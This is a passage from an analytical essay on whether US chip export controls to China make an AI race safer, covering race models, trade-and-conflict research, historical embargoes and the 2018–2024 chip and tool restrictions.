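The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5. Halving the lead or doubling the enmity cuts this to 0.25. In a close race the laggard can overtake by giving up only a little safety, and strong enmity makes it more willing to make that trade.

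Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities also adds risk. They assume each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If that maximum is 1, two teams with full enmity have a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and a 67% chance when both know both capabilities. Halving the enmity reduces these chances to 0% and 42%. With five fully informed teams and full enmity, the chance is 83%.

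Later work suggests that information about rivals' capabilities is often safer than *Racing to the Precipice* implies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory, according to the summary in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Two rivals may learn that they are too far apart to bother racing. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is close to the exception, because the team with the highest score always wins.

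### When a larger lead is more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) describes a race in which a laggard can become more dangerous by falling further behind, which never happens in the basic model. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period they can wait, deploy a modest version that they understand fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.

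If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles at once, and the leader may take more risk to finish first. In that case the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with technology it understands better. More enmity either raises the risk in this model or leaves it unchanged.

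Chip denial could therefore make the race safer if it left China too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if it left China behind and still able to compete. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that third countries could respond to a reckless laggard by helping it catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead, though reducing enmity may work better than either.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants in a laboratory repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, much like the model's frustrated laggard, and those who were ahead chose it less often. This supports the model's account of how laggards behave, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took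 it, not on both players.

Other models are about whether states would stop racing altogether. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma: a state that pauses alone becomes less secure relative to its rival, so both cut safety to the minimum. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues disagree. In their model, each of two states either races toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Whether states pause depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how much they value winning safely.

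Their formulas show that a wider lead can help or hurt. For example, in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a joint pause between level states is stable if each thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. At a lead of 0.2, the leader is willing to pause if the laggard does, but the laggard will join only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

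| Cost of catastrophe (value of winning = 1) | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

Denial that opened up this lead would destroy a possible agreement at a cost of 3, but would remove the need for trust at a cost of 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. It finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, a greater shared risk widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

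### The price of computing power

None of these models contains an export control. The model by Jensen et al. comes closest, because its players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In that model, a chip restriction would raise the price of computing power for one player.

In their model, performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power β. Safety grows with the computing power spent on safety, raised to a power α, but higher performance makes safety harder to achieve, and θ measures how much harder. They call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", which rises with θ. For two identical players, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, or greater than 1 if both kinds of spending have the same returns (α = β). Below the α/β threshold, more expensive chips reduce safety work by more than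 they reduce the danger.

Restrictions on China affect only one player, and the results for that case are less clear-cut. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount for one player can increase the risk of disaster, while a large enough discount makes the risk arbitrarily small, because the favored player no longer has to worry about competition and can spend on safety. A discount for the player that fears disaster more may backfire if its competitor responds by cutting corners on safety. These results only suggest how export controls might affect the race, since a discount for one player is only roughly equivalent to a higher price for the other. Jensen and colleagues also tested the results numerically on many combinations of values but did not prove them.

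### A worked example of chip denial

The basic model can represent chip denial as a change in both the lead and the laggard's enmity. In an example with invented numbers, the United States starts with a lead of 0.20 and China with enmity of 0.40, so American safety is 0.50 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The US government then tightens its chip restrictions in equal steps. Each step adds 0.05 to the American lead by reducing China's computing power. It also raises China's enmity, slightly at first and then more steeply, as Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States means to hold their country back for good. After *d* steps:

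lead = 0.20 + 0.05*d*

enmity = 0.40 + 0.02*d*²

| Steps of denial | US lead | China's enmity | US safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |

Denial reduces the risk up to the second step and increases it after that. By the fifth step, the United States has more than doubled its lead but is no safer than when it started. More denial reduces the risk only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises the rival's enmity. Between the first and second steps, the lead grows by 20% and enmity by 14%, but between the second and third, the lead grows by 17% and enmity by 21%.

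This example has a turning point only because each step of denial adds more enmity than the last. If every step added the same amount, denial would always help if that amount were below 0.10 and always hurt if it were above. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders already assume the worst about American intentions should expect denial to add little enmity, and so should favor more denial.

Only China's enmity matters here, because the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the laggard, China, to overtake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may not be racing toward superintelligence now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In the model's terms, China's enmity could still rise a lot.

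The example also assumes that the larger lead lasts. Suppose the United States stops at the second step, with a lead of 0.30, and China then builds replacement chips while its distrust remains at 0.48. If China recovers more than 60% of the ground it lost, bringing the lead below 0.24, the chance of disaster is higher than it was before any denial.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of chip controls often argue that a large lead would let American developers slow down and make their systems safe. The basic model supports this argument, but it assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety. In the model, the leader gains nothing from finishing sooner or building a more capable system than it needs to win. Jensen and his co-authors say that their result about very large advantages would not strictly hold if developers valued advanced AI for its own sake.

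*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. The leading firm profits from every advance, and the risk of disaster appears once that firm gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the cooperative outcome, the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower races until it catches up, and both then continue at the safe pace. The leader gives up its lead for safety, so it will slow down only if it expects the follower to do so too. In one example, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. A wider lead doesn't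 necessarily make the leader more willing to slow down, since it has more to lose by waiting. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader never slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that fast monitoring limits how far a race goes. Armstrong and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close can only make those teams bolder or more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so each has a reason to show restraint while the other is watching.

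Most of these models also treat each country as a single player. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) acknowledges that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. A lead over China does not protect an American company from domestic competition. Suppose a second American company in the worked example trails the leader by 0.05 and has enmity of 0.10. The leader can then maintain safety of only 0.05/0.10 = 0.50, however far behind China is, so none of the five steps of denial would make the race any safer.

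Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this domestic race. Three companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. One company slowing down on its own achieves much less, because its competitors only partly follow. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in this model.

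By these figures, the common rule takes 51 months longer than racing. If only American companies followed it, a lead over China of several months would cover only a small part of the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that domestic rules of this kind can raise global risk, because a country that slows down alone is exposed to foreign progress. It also finds that an agreed pause between the United States and China becomes harder to keep over time, because both countries' computing power keeps growing and a secret breakout would take less time. Chip restrictions might make breakout time shrink more slowly if they slowed the growth of China's computing power, but an agreement would still have to survive the distrust the restrictions caused.

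The leader in an AI race could also use its lead to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Jensen and his co-authors report that the leader has an incentive to offer this pact if the two are not too close in capability. Chip restrictions could help create such a gap, but the leader would then have to share some of what it had been withholding.

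### What nobody has measured

Researchers can estimate how performance improves with computing power, and companies report how many chips they sell. The models depend just as much on quantities that nobody has measured:

- China's enmity, and how much each restriction adds to it.
- The lead in the units the basic model needs, meaning how much safety a laggard would have to sacrifice to make up for a given shortage of chips.
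- How far computing power improves safety, and how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. Jensen and his co-authors found some evidence on the former, but far less than on performance.
- The chance of catastrophe at a given speed. Gan's 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%.
- How much a developer expects to gain by finishing slightly ahead. Gan chose this value so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, which is itself an assumption.

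## Statistics and history from earlier rivalries

Researchers have no earlier AI races to study, but they have more than a century of records on countries that traded with their rivals. A typical statistical study examines many pairs of countries over many years, looking at how much each pair traded and whether they had a militarized dispute, an incident in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. It then estimates how trade changes the chance of a dispute, after adjusting for other influences such as distance, alliances and military strength.

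### Evidence that trade prevents disputes

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, examined nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. They divided each pair's trade by each country's GDP and used the lower result, because the less dependent country is freer to use force. For two neighboring minor powers with little trade, they estimated a 0.86% chance per year of starting a dispute that killed at least one soldier. For a similar pair with much more trade, the chance was 0.58%, or 32% lower. The chance of any dispute, fatal or not, was 20% lower. To check that peace wasn't simply causing the trade, they took account of each pair's disputes over the previous six or seven years and found that its trade in those years still helped to predict later disputes.

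This result is hard to apply to chips because they make up so little of total trade. Trade between Oneal and Russett's high-trade pair was worth 1.25% of the less dependent country's GDP, and US goods trade with China was already around 2% of American GDP in 2024. The licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 were worth about 0.03% of American GDP for that quarter. Ending those sales would barely change a measure based on the value of all trade, however badly Chinese AI developers needed the chips.

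Oneal and Russett also tested trade expectations theory by assuming that leaders expect past trends to continue. Pairs of countries whose trade had been falling had a 0.55% chance of a fatal dispute, compared with 0.61% for pairs whose trade had risen to the same level. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. But past trade is a poor guide to expectations. A country that fears a cutoff may stockpile, so its imports can rise just when its leaders are most worried.

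Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade to finance and wealth. Using disputes from 1950 onward, Gartzke found that pairs of countries with open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests fought less, and that democracy made no significant difference once he included these factors. Economic development made neighbors less likely to fight, but it also made countries better able to fight far from home. This last finding is not very reassuring about the United States and China, which share no border and are rich enough to send forces that far.

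### Why other studies disagree

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached the opposite conclusion from Oneal and Russett. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars. She found that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely but had little effect on the chance of war. Pairs of countries that depended on each other equally were somewhat more peaceful, but the effect of heavy trade outweighed this benefit.

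Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Barbieri divided a pair's trade by each country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by each country's GDP. Suppose a fairly closed country's trade equals 10% of its GDP, and half of that trade is with one partner. Suppose also that an open country's trade equals 80% of its GDP, and a tenth of that trade is with one partner. The closed country is five times as dependent on its partner by Barbieri's measure (50% against 10%), but the open country is more dependent by Oneal and Russett's (8% against 5%).

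The estimated effect of trade also depends on the control variables. Nathaniel Beck and colleagues found in 1998 that the effect disappeared once they controlled for how long a pair of countries had been at peace. Oneal and Russett objected that trade recovers as peace lasts, so this control can hide some of trade's effect. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), they reran their critics' tests on data from 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

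A harder problem is that conflict reduces trade. Oneal and Russett estimated that a fatal dispute cut trade between two countries by 33% the following year. Businesses may also avoid a country before any fighting starts. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) found that between 1950 and 2019, rivalry could substantially reduce trade even without a war. Two countries that trade little and fight often may therefore trade little because they expect to fight.

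In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade by estimating both together. They found that conflict reduced trade but that trade had no significant effect on conflict. Their method needs an instrument, something that influences trade but affects conflict only through trade. Goenner's *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict* (2011) showed that their instruments failed this test. The instruments were based partly on the size of the two countries' populations and economies, which can affect conflict directly.

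Goenner instead used the previous year's trade and the difference between the two countries in land per person as instruments, and found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) also found in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that trade reduced conflict once they adjusted for distance and size. But the result depends on how the analysis is set up. When Goenner left out distance, the effect of trade was no longer significant and the instruments failed. Keshk and his co-authors later tried 36 versions of their own analysis. Trade significantly increased conflict in eight and significantly reduced it in another eight.

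The most convincing answer to this problem is in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, in which Feng and three co-authors studied how cheaper air freight helped some pairs of countries much more than others. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, so they gained a lot. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Because this difference comes from geography, good relations are unlikely to have caused the extra trade. Doubling trade in this way reduced the chance of militarized conflict by roughly 30%, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which shares an author with the study. The largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia.

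The extra trade also made governments less likely to see each other as threatening competitors. This outcome is the closest in these studies to a capabilities race. But the effect is an average for trade that grew because transport became cheaper, and it may not hold for trade that either government could stop at any time.

### Strategic goods

A shipment of AI chips may strengthen the buyer much more than a shipment of shoes of the same value. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, found that trade in strategic goods promoted peace when the weaker country was worse than its opponent at turning its gains into military power. As the weaker country got better at this, the effect could disappear. Zeng argues that this is because a country that expects to be stronger later can't credibly promise to keep today's agreements, and may accept a temporary loss of trade for a lasting political gain.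 The theory applies to pairs whose power is not extremely unequal, which would include the United States and China. It predicts that selling AI chips to China would do less for peace than selling it most other goods.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, combined a model of world trade with a model of crisis bargaining to estimate what would happen if the United States reduced its dependence on China. Their results come from a simulation based on real trade data, not a test of past behavior. They estimate that China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace in the mid-1990s, and that these had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods and buyers. American tariffs would restore some bargaining power but would also raise the risk of war, since both countries would lose less by fighting.

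Mayer and his co-authors found that a US tariff of 13% on Chinese goods would maximize American consumption in peacetime. Taking the risk of war into account lowered the best tariff to 8%. It returned to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell below 60%. This fits Pham and Scholten's concession that broad restrictions make more sense if one expects a war soon.

### Does trade slow an arms race?

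These studies count militarized disputes, so they can miss an arms race. Oneal and Russett's data include Peru's seizures of American fishing boats as uses of force, but would not include a country that doubled its weapons budget without threatening anyone.

Few studies look at whether trade affects military spending. *Arming in the global economy* (2020) presents a model in which two hostile countries arm to compete for resources. If they trade with each other, they spend less on arms in total, because a country that seizes more resources exports more, which lowers the price of its exports. If each trades only with a friendly third country, they spend more. Data from around the end of the Cold War gave some support to both predictions. Acemoglu and Yared (2010), in *Political Limits to Globalization*, found that over about 20 years, trade grew more slowly in countries whose military spending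 and armed forces grew faster. They regard militarism as a limit on trade, so their result is not evidence that trade restrains arming. Neither study covers a race to develop a new technology, for which the historical cases are a better guide.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain bought about 14% of Germany's exports in 1913, more than any other country did, and Germany was Britain's second-largest market after India. Germany also imported food, fertilizer and raw materials across seas that the British navy could close. London firms insured many of the German merchant ships that the navy would try to capture in a war.

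Britain and Germany had one of the best-known arms races in history while trade between them kept growing. Germany began to build a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, both governments rushed to build ships like it. The German government used trade to justify its fleet, arguing in 1900 that Germany could protect its sea trade and colonies only with a navy strong enough to make even the greatest sea power hesitate to attack. The race slowed after 1912, mainly because Britain had outbuilt Germany and the German government wanted the money for its army.

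German leaders had some reason to expect to lose access to markets. From 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs that would favor trade within the empire, though British voters rejected the idea. British naval planners also studied how to ruin the German economy in a war. Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) argues that the British government adopted a plan to do this quickly through its control of shipping, finance and communications. According to Lambert, the government retreated within weeks of the war's start because the plan was also hurting Britain and neutral countries. Other naval historians, including Matthew Seligmann, think Lambert exaggerated the government's commitment to the plan.

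Historians also disagree about whether trade mattered to the outbreak of war. Copeland emphasizes German fears of exclusion from foreign markets and raw materials. Many historians give more weight to alliances, the Balkan crisis and German fear of Russia's growing army. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which depended on one another relatively little, and that alliances then drew in the more interdependent powers. They conclude that the war was not a failure of interdependence. Even if they are right about the war, trade did not prevent the naval race.

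### The oil embargo on Japan

In the late 1930s Japan bought around 80% of its oil from the United States. It had been at war with China since 1937 and needed the oil for its navy and its army's vehicles and aircraft. In 1939 the US government announced that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, and in 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel and then scrap metal. Japanese leaders could see that more restrictions might follow, so they stockpiled oil, started a synthetic-fuel program that fell far short of its target, and tried to negotiate for more oil from the Dutch East Indies.

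Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, which in practice ended oil sales, and the British and Dutch governments followed. Japan had enough oil for roughly two years, or less in a major war. Each month of negotiation used up some of it, which gave Japan's navy a reason to fight soon if it might have to fight at all. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

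It is unclear whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. He had said publicly that month that cutting off oil earlier would probably have driven Japan into the Dutch East Indies and caused a war. Jonathan Utley argues that Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing and that officials who controlled the frozen funds, notably Dean Acheson, turned the freeze into a total cutoff. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt accepted a full embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Utley is right, the harshest measure came from how officials carried out Roosevelt's policy, and Japanese leaders had no way of knowing that.

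Historians also debate how much the embargo contributed to the war. Without it, Japan might have waited. But the United States also wanted Japan to leave China, which Japanese leaders were unwilling to do, and the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion. The embargo probably affected when Japan attacked more than whether the two countries became enemies.

### The technology embargo on the Soviet bloc

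From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually Japan denied advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Members allowed thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, but the embargo lasted for the whole Cold War, so Soviet leaders did not have to guess whether a cutoff was coming.

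The Soviet government responded by stealing what it couldn't buy. It set up a KGB directorate for Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand agents were working on this worldwide. Some companies sold banned goods willingly. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine at first refused but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

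Estimates of CoCom's effect are inconsistent. The former head of the US Defense Department's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had shrunk the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The economist Philip Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was the greater obstacle. Factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little from adopting new methods. The historian Chris Miller adds that by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip, the West had moved on to newer ones.

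Denying the Soviet Union technology did not stop the arms race, and the country remained a dangerous military rival even though it lagged technologically. The embargo did not rule out cooperation either, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987 while trading little. State Department officials sometimes favored relaxing technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control, so the embargo gave American negotiators something to offer.

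### How chips differ from oil and machine tools

| | Oil in 1941 | Cold War machine tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supplies after a cutoff | Run out | Last for decades | Work for years but fall behind newer chips |
| Amount needed | Constant deliveries | A few machines can matter | Many thousands for a leading model |
| Main ways around a cutoff | Seize oil fields | Steal, smuggle and copy | Stockpile, smuggle, rent abroad and build at home |
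| Target's ability to make its own | Very low | Limited by a planned economy | Growing, but behind the leaders |

A chip embargo puts less pressure on China to go to war than the oil embargo put on Japan, because it does not make China's existing computers stop working by a certain date. The pressure comes from the growing gap between old chips and new ones. Seizing the source of supply is also a worse option for China than it was for Japan, because Taiwan's chip plants need foreign machines and materials to keep running.

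A few smuggled milling machines could improve a whole fleet of submarines, but training a leading AI model takes more than a few smuggled chips. In this respect, Cold War machine tools are more like chip-making equipment, since one lithography machine can help produce chips for years. Chips can still be smuggled in quantity because they are small and valuable.

Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be less effective than CoCom was. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet factories were, and China can retaliate because it supplies minerals and buys so much from American allies. But AI is advancing much faster than submarine propellers did, so a delay of one or two years, which would have made little difference to the Cold War arms race, might matter a great deal.

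## Chip and tool restrictions from 2018 to 2024

For more than twenty years after CoCom closed in 1994, Chinese companies could buy most American chips freely. The US government began to withdraw that access in 2018, first for individual companies and later for whole classes of chips, memory and tools.

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally supplied Iran and North Korea. It agreed to pay $1.19 billion, and BIS held a seven-year ban on American supplies in reserve. BIS imposed the ban in April 2018 because ZTE had paid full bonuses to the employees responsible while claiming to discipline them, according to the Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The department called the ban "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

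American firms supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of ZTE's components, including Qualcomm processors, according to the legal news site JD Supra. ZTE could not build most of its products without them and suspended its main operations within a month of the ban. On May 13 President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, were working to get the company back into business because "too many jobs in China lost" (Fortune, 2018). The next day he linked the rescue to wider trade talks. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board and senior managers, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). ZTE also had to accept compliance officers chosen by the department for ten years.

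At first, other Chinese companies could see the ban as a penalty ZTE had brought on itself. Trump's intervention then made access to American chips look like something a president could grant or withdraw in a negotiation.

Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, was better prepared. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, citing an indictment for evading American sanctions on Iran. American officials also feared that the Chinese government could spy through Huawei's network equipment. Huawei had stockpiled American parts, and TSMC could still make the chips it designed. In May 2020 BIS closed that route by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August it added chips that other companies designed. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. Trump had again mixed punishment with bargaining when he suggested in 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei.

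The Chinese government responded mostly with new laws. It announced a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies two weeks after BIS listed Huawei. In October 2020 it passed a general export control law, which it later used to control mineral exports. Huawei set up a fund that invested in dozens of Chinese chip suppliers, and in 2023 it released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, describes the chip as a major development but notes that Apple and TSMC were already working on the newer 3-nanometer process.

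### ASML's most advanced machine

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, reportedly for at least $120 million. The Dutch government had licensed the sale. The US government could not block it under its own rules because too little of the machine was American, so it lobbied the Dutch and showed their prime minister an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government let the license expire in 2019 and declined to discuss individual cases.

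China's ambassador warned that relations would suffer, but China did not retaliate. SMIC later made 7-nanometer chips with ASML's older machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. BIS extended its restrictions to less advanced tools. It put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and later restricted American tools for processes of 16 nanometers and below at other Chinese factories, according to the research firm TrendForce in StorageNewsletter's *US Department of Commerce Again Imposes Restrictions on China*.

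### Sullivan's change of aim

American officials had traditionally judged a sale to China by who would use the product and how far it lagged behind the best American technology. For example, BIS added four Chinese organizations to its Entity List in 2015 because it believed their supercomputers were helping to develop nuclear weapons.

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that required the country to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). BIS officials quoted his call for as large a lead as possible when they presented new chip controls a month later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's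 *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022).

Suppose the best chip doubles in speed every two years. Under a sliding scale that keeps China two doublings behind, Chinese companies can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best, and their chips improve as quickly as everyone else's. If the US government instead keeps the limit where it is today, the chips they can buy are a quarter as fast as the best now, an eighth as fast in two years and a thirty-second as fast in six.

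In trade expectations theory, a fixed limit is more alarming because the buyer expects to fall further behind even if the seller never tightens the rules. A Chinese company also could not protect its supply by avoiding military work, because Sullivan's policy, as Foreign Affairs observed, in effect stopped distinguishing between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. The policy had no obvious stopping point. In the earlier worked example, denying chips made the race safer only until enmity began to grow faster than the lead. A government that wants the largest possible lead would go past that point.

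Sullivan also praised the controls on Russia as a "new strategic asset" that could "impose costs on adversaries", which Chinese leaders had reason to take as a warning. But he limited the new aim to a few technologies, and in April 2023 he denied that the United States was imposing a "technology blockade". A Chinese official who believed him could still have expected most trade to continue, but Xi apparently didn't, since he accused the United States that year of a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China, as Farrell and Newman recount.

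### The October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new aim into practice three weeks after the speech with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip had a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. BIS would refuse most applications. It applied the same limits abroad through the foreign direct product rule.

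BIS also restricted supplies to any factory in China that made:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, with modern three-dimensional transistors
- DRAM at 18 nanometers or below
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security generally refused licenses for Chinese-owned factories and considered foreign-owned ones case by case, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). American citizens and residents needed a license to help such factories, even if the equipment they worked with was entirely foreign.

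The official reasons were mainly military: nuclear weapons design, missiles, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. But BIS also objected to China making such chips itself, saying this was contrary to American security interests. The Chinese government therefore could not satisfy BIS by buying less from American companies and making more at home. In December, it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization.

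If Dutch and Japanese companies had sold China the tools that American companies no longer could, the controls would have hurt American toolmakers without doing much to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own controls in 2023. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a political success but points out that neither country ever matched all the American rules. For example, neither banned its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

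### Nvidia's redesigns and the 2023 revision

Nvidia's A100 chip performed 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore needed a license. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the more powerful H100 in a similar way.

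BIS responded in October 2023 with a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that BIS dropped the test of connection speed that Nvidia had designed around. BIS replaced it with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The strictest class now included chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, according to Mondaq. A second class covered weaker chips that BIS thought were still useful for training military AI. These chips had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily.

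| Chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | License for China under 2022 rule | License for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

After the revision, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of the second class. BIS also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries.

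Three days after the revision, the Chinese government announced that it would require licenses for graphite exports. Chinese companies had learned that a chip they could legally buy one year might be illegal the next, which gave them a reason to order early.

### Memory and tools in December 2024

By then China could make its own AI processors, but these relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted memory stacks that delivered more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Every HBM stack in production exceeded this limit. A stack of HBM3, then a common type, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7.4 per square millimeter. BIS limited bandwidth per unit of area rather than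 total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Through the foreign direct product rule, the limit applied to SK hynix and Samsung as well as Micron.

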